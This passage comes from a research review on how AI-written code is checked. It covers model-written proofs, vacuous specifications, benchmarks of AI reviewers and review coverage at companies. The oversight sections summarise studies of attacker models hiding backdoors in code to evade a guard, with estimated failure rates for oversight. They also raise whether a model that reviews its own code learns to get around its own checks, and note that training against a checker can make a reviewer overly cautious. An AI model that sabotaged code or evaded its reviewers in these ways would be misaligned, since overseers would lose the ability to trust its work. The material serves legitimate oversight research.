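The most recent model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and newer models might do better. Each model also had only one attempt, while human developers can usually revise a change after comments, so METR doesn't conclude that the models lacked the ability. The maintainers also turned down about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had accepted. They worked without the usual automated checks, and the issues were old, but the result suggests that approval depends partly on who reviews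 a change and when.

Ordinary tests can also miss security flaws, because they mostly imitate legitimate users. Kadam cites the BaxBench benchmark, whose creators attacked AI-written server programs that had passed their functional tests. The attacks succeeded on about half of them. In Kadam's own tests on another benchmark, SusVibes, leading agents wrote working but insecure code for about four in ten tasks. A reviewer therefore still has to consider security when a test suite is the main check, as it can be when an agent ports a large program to another language.

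### Letting AI write the proofs

Proofs can be far longer than the programs they verify, and until recently models were poor at writing them. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) summarises results from the 2025 vericoding benchmark, in which models received a formal specification and had to write a program and its proof. In total, 82.2% of the problems in Dafny, 44.3% in Verus and 26.8% in Lean were solved by at least one model. The best single model, GPT-5, solved 30.9% in Verus and 17.9% in Lean. Part of the difference between the three languages comes from the tools, since *AlgoVeri* (2026) gave models the same specifications in all three and also found Dafny the easiest.

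Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) collected 1,006 programming-contest problems for *VeriContest* and tested ten models on each stage of the work separately. The best, GPT-5.5, had the following success rates.

| Task | What the model received | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Write the program | Description in English | 97.5% |
| Write the specification | Description in English | 57.2% |
| Write the proof | Specification and program | 13.8% |
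| Write all three | Description in English | 6.8% |

Later in the year, a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed the proof stage. It proved all 1,325 theorems that Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) derived from 1,007 problems in the benchmark for *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. The result isn't directly comparable with GPT-5.5's, because the agents worked in Lean and could revise each proof for up to three hours. Even so, Lean accepted 71% of the proofs at the first official check. The progress is recent. In a smaller trial, Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none of the theorems it attempted, while its successor, Haiku 5.5, proved all ten at every setting except the lowest.

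Serbanuta and colleagues work for Asymptotic, the company that makes the verifier. Their central claim is still more credible than most company results, because Lean's kernel checks a proof the same way regardless of who wrote it. But the kernel can't check whether the theorem is the right one to prove. The researchers had to restate every specification in their tool's format, and AI agents did this for 239 problems. Test cases confirmed 658 of the restated specifications. An AI agent reviewed the rest, some only by sampling, and found no errors.

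Writing the right specification is now the harder task. Even if every proof had succeeded, GPT-5.5 could have completed at most about 57% of the problems, because its specifications for the rest were wrong.

### Proofs of too little

A verifier can also accept a program without proving anything about its answers. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle et al., 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce a method that Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula published in 2025, in which the model writes a program in Dafny and a compiler turns it into Python. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs for HumanEval, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition. For these, the verifier had shown that the program was well formed and would finish, but not that its answer would be right. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a separately defined specification.

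The remaining 3.4% had independent postconditions, and some of those may have been good. Most of the programs worked, since 92.6% of all attempts passed the basic tests. The method's prompt also used examples without postconditions, so the result doesn't show that the model couldn't write them. But a team that read "99% verified" would greatly overestimate what the verifier had checked.

Vempaty and colleagues built their own system, which requires every proof to refer to a named specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of the system's fully verified programs still failed hidden tests. In a simplified example of how this can happen, the task is to return the largest number in a list, but the specification, named `MaxCorrect`, only requires a result that isn't negative. A program that always returns 0 meets that requirement, even though the correct answer for the list [5,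 3, 7] is 7. Some of the failures may have had other causes, such as errors in translation to Rust or in the tests.

Correct code can also have a weak specification. On the VeriContest problems from the website LeetCode, 1,316 of the system's programs were fully verified and passed their tests, but only 41% of those also passed all of the benchmark's checks, which include checks on the specification.

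Expert review doesn't reliably catch weak specifications either. Xie and colleagues had a coding agent write most of their specifications, and experts then reviewed each one for completeness, looking for any that would accept wrong outputs. Afterwards, the researchers ran the postconditions on outputs they knew to be wrong, and found that 60 postconditions, about 6% of the benchmark, accepted at least one. In one problem, a program must return the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for both if the number is absent. The specification accepted −9 and −8 as an answer.

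Running a specification on wrong answers lets people judge examples rather than logic. The shop's owners may not be able to read a formal specification, but they can say that a £50 order with a £4.99 delivery charge is wrong. If the specification accepts that bill, it needs correcting. However, Xie and colleagues could convert only 85% of their postconditions into a form that would run, and a person or tool still has to come up with wrong answers that expose the specification's mistakes. This method will reveal the voucher problem only if one of the examples includes a voucher.

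### Whether shorter means easier

A common reply to these difficulties is that a specification is at least shorter than the program, and often it is. A specification for a sorting function only has to require that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input, however long the code is. A specification can also stay the same when the code changes. If an agent rewrites the shop's billing code every week, the owners can approve one specification and let the verifier check every new version against it. A team could then spend a day on the specification even if it didn't have time to spend a day on every change.

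But some specifications are nearly as long as the code. The longest specification in VeriContest has 220 lines, and the longest program has 334. Serbanuta and colleagues show the specification for a function that reverses the digits of a number. It is about as long as the function and, much like the function, works through the digits one at a time to define the right answer. A reviewer of such a specification is in effect reading a second program, which can have its own bugs.

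Short statements can also be hard to judge. Kaufman and colleagues' participants spent about two minutes on each postcondition and still approved half of the wrong ones. So shorter statements help most when reviewers have too much to read, and much less when the logic is difficult.

The verification results also come from self-contained problems with complete descriptions. VeriContest leaves out programs that need floating-point arithmetic (the usual way computers handle decimals) or certain complex data structures, because Verus doesn't support them. Most business software has no complete description, so somebody would have to write one. For the shop, that person would have to define the amount that must reach £50, which would at least prompt the owners to decide whether vouchers count.

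## Tests of AI models as code reviewers

A team that has too much code to read and no complete specification to verify it against can have a second model review every change. The value of this review depends on how many faults the model misses and how often it reports faults that aren't there.

### OpenAI's deployed reviewer

In December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues described the AI reviewer that checks every pull request at OpenAI. By October of that year, it was also handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day. Most earlier AI reviewers, like CriticGPT, were given little more than the code under review, which made them fast but hid faults such as the voucher problem from them.

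OpenAI's reviewer can open any file in the repository and run code. When the team gave GPT-5 these abilities, the model caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for review improved its reviews further. The comparison used recent changes to popular open-source projects, and people graded the comments.

Engineers at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had a similar experience, according to *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026). They first tried several existing AI review tools, which worked fairly well but weren't flexible enough for a company of Cloudflare's size. They then pasted diffs into a prompt and got vague suggestions, invented syntax errors, and advice to add error handling to functions that already had it. Their current system sends a large change to up to seven specialised AI reviewers. A coordinating model removes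 duplicate and weak complaints, and checks uncertain ones against the source code. Each reviewer's instructions list what to report and what to ignore. For example, the security reviewer is told to ignore risks that depend on unlikely conditions.

Both companies gave up some possible findings so that engineers would keep reading the rest. OpenAI's formula for the value of a comment takes the expected saving, then subtracts the cost of checking the comment and the expected cost of a false alarm. Setting the total to zero gives the lowest probability at which a comment breaks even:

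minimum P(correct) = (cost of human verification + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)

Suppose a review comment takes ten minutes to check and a false alarm wastes another fifteen. A comment that would save two hours if correct is worth making if it has at least a 19% chance of being correct (25 ÷ 135). One that would save half an hour needs a 56% chance, and one that would save less than ten minutes is never worth making. A reviewer that follows this rule will report a possible security hole but not a spelling mistake in a code comment, even when the mistake is certain.

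OpenAI keeps this reviewer separate from the checks it uses to train its coding models, partly because those checks can tolerate more false alarms. Another reason, according to the team, is that a model trained hard against a checker learns to satisfy that checker's criteria, and may pick up habits, such as excessive caution, that make it a worse reviewer for people.

In use, the reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's cloud coding agent. Authors change the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written pull requests. These response rates don't measure precision, because an author may ignore a correct comment or make a harmless change because it is easier than arguing, especially when an agent does the editing. The figures also don't measure how many faults remained in the 64% of agent-written pull requests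 that received no comment.

The team also tested recall by giving the newer reviewer varying amounts of computation to find issues that an earlier AI reviewer had found in OpenAI's codebase and people had confirmed. It found a large share of the serious issues with a small fraction of the tokens that writing the code had taken, which fits the theoretical idea that checking can take less computation than producing. But it found fewer of the known issues in model-written code than in human-written code, and its recall on model-written code fell faster as the computation budget shrank. Recall is probably lower on faults that nobody has noticed, since an AI reviewer had already found every issue in the test.

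### Known bugs in real projects

Yang and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, built a benchmark from bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. Human reviewers had pointed out about half of the bugs before the change was merged. The rest had escaped review and were reported later. For these, the researchers found the earlier change that had last touched the repaired lines, and used a model to filter out cases where that change hadn't caused the bug. The benchmark has 1,000 review tasks from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two large company codebases. The researchers checked a sample of 40 bugs by hand and found that 37 were real and detectable.

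The AI reviewers could explore the repository and run code, and nobody told them that the change contained a bug. A bug counted as found if it appeared among the reviewer's five most serious comments. Claude Opus 5, the best model tested, found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed, or 71.9% overall. A review took about ten minutes and cost about $3.

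AI reviewers performed up to 25.5% worse on the company codebases than on the open-source projects. They did much better on bugs visible in the diff, which made up only 23% of the bugs in the company codebases, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. But the difference in visibility explains only about a fifth of the drop. The models may also have known the public projects from their training data, which can't be true of the private ones.

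Across all the runs, the reviewers opened the file that contained the bug 95.6% of the time and commented on it 80.2% of the time, but identified the bug only 56.2% of the time, so searching the repository was rarely the obstacle. A reviewer could likewise open the shop's voucher file and fail to connect it with the delivery charge. Running the program might help in such cases, but the models ran code in only about 8% of their steps. In one run, Opus 5 installed development tools and built the project to prove that the result lacked a required file. The way a change is presented, including the author's own description of it, can also sway AI reviewers.

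Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the best AI reviewer would together catch 82.1% of the bugs, made up of the half that people had caught and 64.2% of the rest. The calculation depends on people finding as much when they have an AI review in front of them. The developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment did not. Using both is still worthwhile if each catches what the other misses, and there is some evidence that they do. Human reviewers were better at catching maintainability problems, while the AI reviewers were better at catching severe bugs.

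The benchmark measures recall, not precision. Opus 5 made about six comments per change, and the test checked only for one known bug. The other comments may have described real faults or wasted an engineer's time. The test also omits bugs that nobody reported, so the true share of faults found is unknown.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports review without a human only for narrow changes where a mistake would do little harm. That seems right for now, because the best model missed more than a third of the bugs that had got past a human reviewer. But the best score rose by about half in the five months to July 2026, so any fixed limit on what models review alone may soon be out of date.

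### Patches that pass their tests

An AI reviewer is most useful where the tests have failed to expose a fault. In November 2026, Shen, Zhang and Wang examined such cases in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* They took 90 patches to Django, a Python web framework, that various coding agents had written for SWE-bench Verified and that had all passed the benchmark's own tests. The researchers ran stricter tests, rechecked each result against written rules, and classed 55 of the patches as wrong and 35 as correct.

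Three models in Anthropic's Claude 5.5 family reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. They could read the repository and run tests, but had no internet access. The table shows the share of wrong patches that each model approved.

| | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% |
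| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% |

More effort helped every model, but even the best setting approved 45% of the wrong patches. False alarms were much rarer. Opus rejected 2 of the 35 correct patches at every setting, and Haiku at medium effort rejected the most, 7. If one patch in six is wrong, 83% are correct before review, compared with 91% of the patches that Opus approves at medium effort.

In 111 of the 290 cases where a model approved a wrong patch, its comments named the defect that made the patch wrong. The prompt had told the models to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered, so they may have decided that the defect didn't matter. An AI reviewer might point out that a voucher can take a customer below £50, but still approve the delivery change because the owners never mentioned vouchers. A maintainer would have to read the comments as well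 as the verdict to see that warning and decide whether it mattered.

Some of these approvals may have been right. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the description of the problem may not require what the failing test checks. Without those 32 patches, none of the three models shows a reliable benefit from high effort. Only 6 wrong patches broke something the description clearly required, and Opus at medium or high effort approved just 1 of those. So 45% may greatly overstate how often Opus approves a patch a maintainer would call wrong, but six patches are too few for a better estimate.

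Two of the three authors have a competing interest. Shen develops Trust My Bot, a tool that puts every change through an AI reviewer, and Zhang is a member of the project. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models under test, wrote the analysis code, calculated the statistics and drafted the paper. The commercial interest is a minor concern, because the paper concludes that no setting is a strong gate, and the researchers registered their plan for Opus before collecting the data. The use of AI is a bigger concern. Opus also judged which tests required more than the description did, and no person checked those judgements, even though they excuse many of its own approvals.

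### Complaints about correct code

AI reviewers in an earlier experiment made the opposite mistake: they often rejected correct code. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty solution. The models had to judge whether each solution met the requirement without running the code. GPT-4o, for example, rejected 26% of the correct solutions to the HumanEval exercises and 36% of those in a second set, MBPP.

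GPT-4o reviewed code more harshly when it also had to explain each rejection and supply a fix. Under those instructions, it rejected 73% of the correct HumanEval solutions and 88% of the correct MBPP ones. It approved almost no faulty code, but this is little evidence of skill because it rejected most of the correct code too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash also became harsher, but by much less.

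The prompt asked for the verdict before any explanation, so the model had no written reasoning to help it decide. The longest version of the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix only if the answer was no, which may have suggested that the code contained an error. Jin and Chen sorted the reasons the models gave for about 4,200 false rejections. Nearly half were broad claims that the logic was wrong, often without an input that would show it, and another 14% relied on requirements the models had made up.

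Shen and colleagues' models rarely rejected correct code. They were newer, could run the program, and were instructed not to reject a patch over matters such as style or performance. Of their 232 rejections, 216 included a concrete failing input or the result of a command. Jin and Chen similarly suggest running tests on both the original code and the model's proposed fix before anyone acts on the model's complaint. If the original passes and the fix changes nothing that the requirement covers, an engineer can ignore the complaint.

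False alarms also appear to be a problem outside experiments. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) analysed agent-written pull requests on GitHub. Among those that received comments but no formal decision, 45% of the 281 reviewed only by bots were merged, compared with 68% of the 1,176 reviewed only by people. Pull request authors or maintainers closed 35% of the bot-only group and 22% of the human-only group without merging them.

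Chowdhury and colleagues blame noisy comments for part of this difference. They searched the comments on the 98 abandoned bot-only pull requests for words connected with serious problems, such as crashes or security holes. In 60% of those pull requests, fewer than a third of the comments contained such words. But they didn't check merged pull requests, whose comments may have been just as noisy. Also, a maintainer who comments on a pull request is already interested in it, which would raise the human-only merge rate even if the bots' comments were excellent.

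The study is better evidence of how little attention review bots get than of how accurate they are. Chowdhury and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which developers acted on 60% of human comments but only 0.9% to 19.2% of bot comments, depending on the bot. OpenAI's figures of 46% and 53% are far higher, but they come from the company that makes the reviewer and cover a tool tuned to post only comments that are likely to be worth reading.

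### Debates with a model as judge

Another model can also judge whether an AI reviewer's complaint is valid. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) tested this with a debate. One model solved a problem and defended its answer, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In comparison runs, the judge received arguments only from the model that had written the answer.

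The problems were 976 programming-contest tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles. The researchers scored the judges on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers, so a judge who approves everything does badly. The table shows how much adding the critic changed the score.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +7 or +14, depending on the prompt |
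| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (could be chance) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings, but in only one of the three that involved code. Where it helped, it cut the rate of wrong approvals by 7 to 10 percentage points and left the rate of false rejections about the same. Having a second model defend the answer did not produce the same gain on code, so the benefit came from the criticism and not just from more text.

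Pairings succeeded when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. In the examined cases where gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had worked through the problem itself 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one. It had started to summarise what the critic said instead of checking it, much like a person who relies too heavily on a tool. This explanation of why some pairings succeeded is only a plausible hypothesis, because there were just five pairings.

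The critic's opening statement produced nearly all of the benefit. In the three successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether or not they saw the rebuttals. In the theory of debate, each additional exchange lets the judge settle harder questions, but the models here had no special training in debate and might not have been able to use the extra turns well. For a team that wants to use debate today, one independent critique takes less compute and works about as well.

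The successful judges scored within three points of the critic's accuracy, so a team with a trustworthy critic could use its verdict without a judge. A judge is mainly useful when the critic can't be trusted, but the experiment didn't include a dishonest critic.

### When the reviewer falls further behind

The pairings in those debates were fixed, but the gap between a weak judge and a strong author can grow as models improve. To study its effect, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, borrowed the Elo rating system from chess. They had models play four games in which a "guard" tries to stop an "attacker", and gave every model a separate rating for each role. The guard's chance of winning depends on the difference between the two ratings:

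P(guard wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((attacker's rating − guard's rating) ÷ 400))

Equal ratings give the guard a 50% chance, and a guard rated 400 points below the attacker has a 9% chance.

In the game about code, the attacker adds a backdoor to a working program. It wins if the altered program still passes its ordinary tests, gives a wrong answer on an input the attacker chose, and gets past the guard's inspection. Engels and colleagues compared the models' ratings in each game with their general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. More capable attackers did much better at the backdoor game, while more capable guards did only slightly better.

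The researchers fitted curves to these results to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the overseen model were 400 points ahead in general ability. The estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for backdoors and 9.4% for a simulated escape attempt. All four fall further as the overseen model becomes stronger. The higher estimate for debate doesn't apply directly to code, because the main debate experiment used general-knowledge questions.

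These estimates allow for a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Oversight succeeds only if every check does, so the probabilities of success multiply. In one hypothetical case, the final model is 800 points ahead of the first guard, both roles improve at the same rate, and guarding is easy enough to give the guard a 400-point head start.

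| Links in the chain | Guard's chance at each link | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

In this invented example, the chain works best with four links, but even then it fails two times in three. Without the head start, the guard would be the weaker player at every link, and adding links would make failure more likely. The calculation also assumes that a model that passes its check can be trusted to check the next one.

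The 10% figure for backdoors is a projection. In the games themselves, even the strongest attackers won only about half the time against the weakest guards. More capable attackers won more often because more of their backdoors worked, but guards were no more likely to miss a working backdoor from a strong model than from a weak one. Engels and colleagues add that the backdoors were simple and often obvious to people. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that reviewers were already losing the ability to spot sabotage in 2025, though it suggests that a more capable guard alone would not have helped much. AI reviewers have since become much better at finding accidental bugs, as rising scores on Yang and colleagues' benchmark show, but that benchmark includes no attackers.

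### One model as author and reviewer

Chowdhury and colleagues note that review bots often check code written by the same provider's coding agents. At OpenAI, the coding agent and the reviewer are the same underlying model given different tasks. Such a reviewer can be accurate on average and still be poor at checking code the same model wrote.

Suppose an AI reviewer normally finds 72% of faults, and an agent makes 50 faulty changes. If 20 of those faults come from a misreading that the reviewer shares, it will miss all 20 and find 72% of the other 30, which is only 43% of the total. Misread requirements are the faults most likely to be shared. A model that takes "£50 or more" to mean "more than £50" when it writes the delivery code may read the phrase the same way when it reviews it. The reviewer is more likely to catch a careless slip, such as using the wrong variable.

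Trębacz and colleagues say that they have no clean, direct way to measure this risk, or to tell whether the model is learning to get around its own checks. They consider the reviewer similarly effective on agent-written and human-written pull requests, but their figures are a little less reassuring. Pull request authors acted on a smaller share of the comments on agent-written code, and the reviewer found a smaller share of the known issues in it. Shared blind spots would produce both results, but so would agent-written code that is harder to review, or authors who care less about code they didn't write.

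The code changes in Yang and colleagues' benchmark date from 2015 to 2026, so people presumably wrote most of them. If AI reviewers generally have lower recall on model-written code, the best one would find less than 71.9% of the bugs in the code that now most needs checking.

Using a different model as the reviewer may have limited benefit, because different models may miss the same things. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, Opus at medium effort rejected 29 of the 55 wrong patches and Haiku at high effort rejected 27. If their errors had been independent, both would have rejected about 14 of the same patches, and together they would have caught about 42. In fact, both rejected 22, and together they caught 34. The two models come from the same family, which may explain some of the overlap. Some patches may also be hard for any reviewer, or wrong only by an overly strict test.

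Yang and colleagues compared reviews that pooled three attempts by one model with reviews that pooled one attempt from each of three models. The single-model reviews found about 61% of the bugs and the mixed reviews about 60%. Mixing models should have helped more if the models missed very different bugs. However, two of the three mixed models came from OpenAI, so this wasn't a strong test of mixing providers.

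Similar training data could be one source of shared errors. Opus 5.5 could reproduce many of the official Django fixes from memory. When it seemed to rely on that memory in a review, it approved 71% of the wrong patches, compared with 46% in other reviews. It may have approved patches because they resembled the fix it remembered, without checking whether they worked, but patches with well-known fixes may also have been harder to judge. A model trained on the same public code could easily write a wrong patch that resembles the official fix. This particular problem would not arise with new private code.

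Models can also miss the same error because they all lack the same information. If the shop's owners settled the voucher rule in a meeting and nobody wrote it down, no model can check the code against it. Using a different model as the reviewer would help less than writing the rule down or involving a person who was at the meeting.

A more direct test would have several models write code for the same tasks, then review their own and one another's code. Independent tests would identify the faults. If each model missed more faults than the other reviewers in its own code, but no more than they did in code by other models, the difference on its own code would measure how much worse it is at finding its own mistakes.

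## What company and open-source records show

Companies and open-source projects log who opened each pull request, who approved it, what people wrote about it, how long it took, and whether anyone later undid it. These logs cover far more work than any experiment could. They omit faults that nobody noticed, but they show how much reviewing people did. The simplest measure of that is review coverage, the share of merged changes that at least one person other than the author formally reviewed.

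### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of doubling their productivity within twelve months by using AI, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) traces the results through 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026. The company shared its data on condition of anonymity and took no part in the analysis. It set no limit on what engineers could spend on AI tools, so the researchers regard its gains as an upper bound for other firms.

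The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. The typical pull request had also grown from 35 lines to 61, so developers hadn't met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

Because the company had also hired, total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people who reviewed them rose only 1.5-fold. The table shows the share of pull requests that received each kind of review, and the corresponding counts for a company that starts with 100 pull requests and ends with 310.

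| | Share before | Share after | Number before | Number after | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 | 1.7× |
| A person approved it without comment | 50% | 47% | 50 | 146 | 2.9× |
| No person reviewed it | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 | 9× |
| An AI reviewer commented (with or without a person) | 19% | 84% | 19 | 260 | 14× |

The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

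That figure depends on the 89% baseline. He and colleagues measure the growth in volume from January to April 2025, but the starting month for the 89% is less clear. The rise would be less than sevenfold if coverage in those months was 85%, and more than twelvefold if it was 92%. The other rows offer some reassurance. Divided among 1.5 times as many reviewers, they imply about the same number of commented reviews per person as before and about twice as many silent approvals, which is the pattern He and colleagues found when they counted the typical reviewer's reviews directly.

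Reviewers commented on about as many changes as before and approved twice as many without comment. The rest of the growth was in changes that no person reviewed. The paper's statement that the load per reviewer doubled appears to come from dividing the growth in all pull requests (3.1-fold) by the growth in the number of reviewers (1.5-fold). If we count only the pull requests that a person reviewed, the load per reviewer rose about 1.6-fold.

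Each person was reviewing more changes than before, and nearly all of the extra ones were approved without comment, which takes the least effort. Some of those approvals may still have been careful, since a reviewer who reads a change closely and finds nothing wrong may have nothing to write.

### Waiting for a reviewer

The study by He and colleagues also compared AI-written pull requests with others of the same size that the same developer opened in the same month. The AI-written ones waited about 15% longer for a first human review, and then took about 20% longer to be merged after that review. They received about 9% more human comments but did not go through more rounds of revision.

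The researchers read this as a sign that reviewers engaged more with the AI-written code, not that the code needed more rework. It could also be that developers take longer to answer questions about code they didn't write. The changes that the company labels as AI-written also aren't a random sample, and they may be more complicated than other changes of the same size.

At the worst point in 2025, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests across the company took at least 66 hours from first commit to merge. The delay shrank in early 2026, but only because more changes bypassed human reviewers, who were no faster than before. For pull requests that a person reviewed with comments, the same measure rose from about 63 hours before the surge to a peak of 114, and was still around 73 in 2026. Late in the period, the company began to let an automated process approve some changes after an AI review.

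Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, find signs of a similar bottleneck in the wider economy. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort in making software, which means AI can't easily replace the human part. In the standard economic formula, if the two kinds of effort start with equal weight, ten times as much AI work with the same human effort would raise output by only about 26%. They also find a moderate rise in the number of new apps across four large app marketplaces, but no rise in total use. This is at best indirect evidence about reviewers, because the human bottleneck could lie in review, in deciding what to build, or in testing it with customers.

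### Letting low-risk changes through at Meta

Meta has the same problem on a larger scale. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Meta staff, reports that the average change merged by a person grew by 105.9% in significant lines of code in a year, while the number of changes per developer grew by 51%. If both figures describe the same changes, each developer now produces about 3.1 times as much code. Meta attributes more than 80% of the growth in the number of changes to AI agents. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours is falling, though the paper gives no figure for the fall, and thousands of changes are waiting in some large groups.

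The company's response is a system called RADAR, which can approve a change with no human review. A change has to pass every stage:

1. Fixed rules exclude open-source code, code that falls under financial-reporting law, and other sensitive areas.
2. A machine-learning model estimates the risk that the change will cause an incident in the live product. Trusted automated sources qualify if their change is in the safest 50%, but for code submitted by people the usual limit is the safest 5%.
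3. An AI reviewer reads the code. It must be at least 8 out of 10 confident and must place every edit in a safe category, such as removing unused code or adding tests.

RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000 of them. The changes it reviewed were reverted (undone) a third as often as other changes and caused live incidents a fiftieth as often.

RADAR handles the changes that were already least likely to cause trouble, so these figures don't show that it reviews code better than people do. In an example Adams and colleagues use to illustrate the risk model, flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% of changes would then contain the remaining 40%, so even before review, their incident rate would be less than a thirteenth of the flagged group's.

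Meta's experts examined the incidents by hand and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them, but this is easy to misjudge in hindsight. A more reliable test would be to give human reviewers a random sample of the changes that RADAR approves and count the faults they find.

Meta also relaxed the risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues see no sign that this reduced safety, but they report reverts and incidents only for the whole period, so the average could hide a rise after the limit was relaxed. They also claim that RADAR cuts the median time to close a change by "over 330%", but a time cannot fall by more than 100%. They may mean that changes with human review took more than four times as long.

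One of RADAR's main sources is another Meta system, RACER, an AI agent that carries out routine jobs such as removing dead code. It was merging about 3,000 changes a week, 59% of them without any human revision. A person may still have reviewed those changes and found nothing to revise.

### Who counts as the author in open source

Three recent studies compare AI-written and human-written changes in the same repositories on GitHub, the site that hosts most open-source projects. They find very different levels of human review. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) and *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) both draw on AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by coding agents. Bodkin and colleagues collected their own data from AI-related repositories. The percentages in the table are calculated from the counts in each paper.

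| Study | Pull requests | Share with human review or feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Merged, opened from an agent's own account | 98% |
| | Merged, opened by a person working with AI | 21% |
| | Merged, opened by a person, no AI identified | 80% |
| Duma and colleagues | Opened by AI agents | 30% |
| | Opened by people, same repositories | 31% |
| Bodkin and colleagues, April–June 2026 | Merged, with traces of AI | 70% |
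| | Merged, without traces of AI | 78% |
| | Merged, from accounts with very high volume | 22% |

The gap between 98% and 21% has a lot to do with who opens the pull request. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to write the shop's delivery change, then reads the result. If the agent opens the pull request from its own account, the engineer's comments count as outside feedback. If the engineer opens it, the same reading isn't recorded, and the change counts as unreviewed unless a second person responds. A project could therefore raise its measured review coverage by switching to agents with their own accounts, without anyone reading more code.

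That doesn't explain the gap between 21% and 80%, since people opened the pull requests in both groups. Here a second person does seem to have been involved less often when the author used AI. The gap was widest for authors who had no earlier code in the project. When they used AI, 87% of their merged changes had no feedback from another person, compared with 23% when they didn't. The average merge took about four hours with AI and nearly four days without it.

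Gao and colleagues suggest that people used AI for easier tasks, but didn't test this. Some of the people they call outsiders may be established maintainers, because somebody with permission must merge each change and the study couldn't tell when one person had two usernames. Fewer than 1,800 people opened all the AI-assisted pull requests, compared with about 24,000 for the human-only ones, so a few prolific users could have a large effect on the result.

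Duma and colleagues find no such gap. In repositories with both AI-written and human-written pull requests, people reviewed about three in ten of each. The AI-written ones were more likely to receive some review (71% compared with 65%), but it usually came from an AI reviewer. The study's main finding, that most AI-generated pull requests receive no review at all, comes from a wider set of repositories.

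About 26% of human comments on AI-written pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with 2% on human-written ones. Excluding those instructions and commands to other automated tools, agent-written pull requests that a person reviewed received an average of 1.4 human comments, compared with 2.4 for human-written pull requests that a person reviewed.

Duma and colleagues sorted comments into these categories using text patterns that match an agent's name together with a verb such as "fix" or "run", so the categories reflect a comment's wording rather than how carefully the reviewer checked the code. A reviewer who spotted the shop's £50 mistake and told the agent to fix it would count as steering an agent, while one who wrote "thanks" would count as reviewing.

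Bodkin and colleagues also find only a small difference between pull requests with and without traces of AI, and it disappears when they weight each project by its number of regular contributors. They also examined 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' merged changes in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. Part of that fall comes from repositories that became active later. In repositories active throughout, people reviewed 44% of the changes in June 2026. The researchers chose the accounts by volume alone, so some may run ordinary scripts without AI.

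The share of merged changes from these 42 accounts grew from about 5% to 15%, and by spring 2026 they were responsible for 38% of unreviewed changes. Coverage across all the repositories fell from 76% to 69% over the two years. Without the 42 accounts, it would have been 77% in both periods. So the decline that He and colleagues saw among ordinary developers at one company hasn't happened in these open-source projects, at least in formal coverage.

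### Comments per change and comments per line

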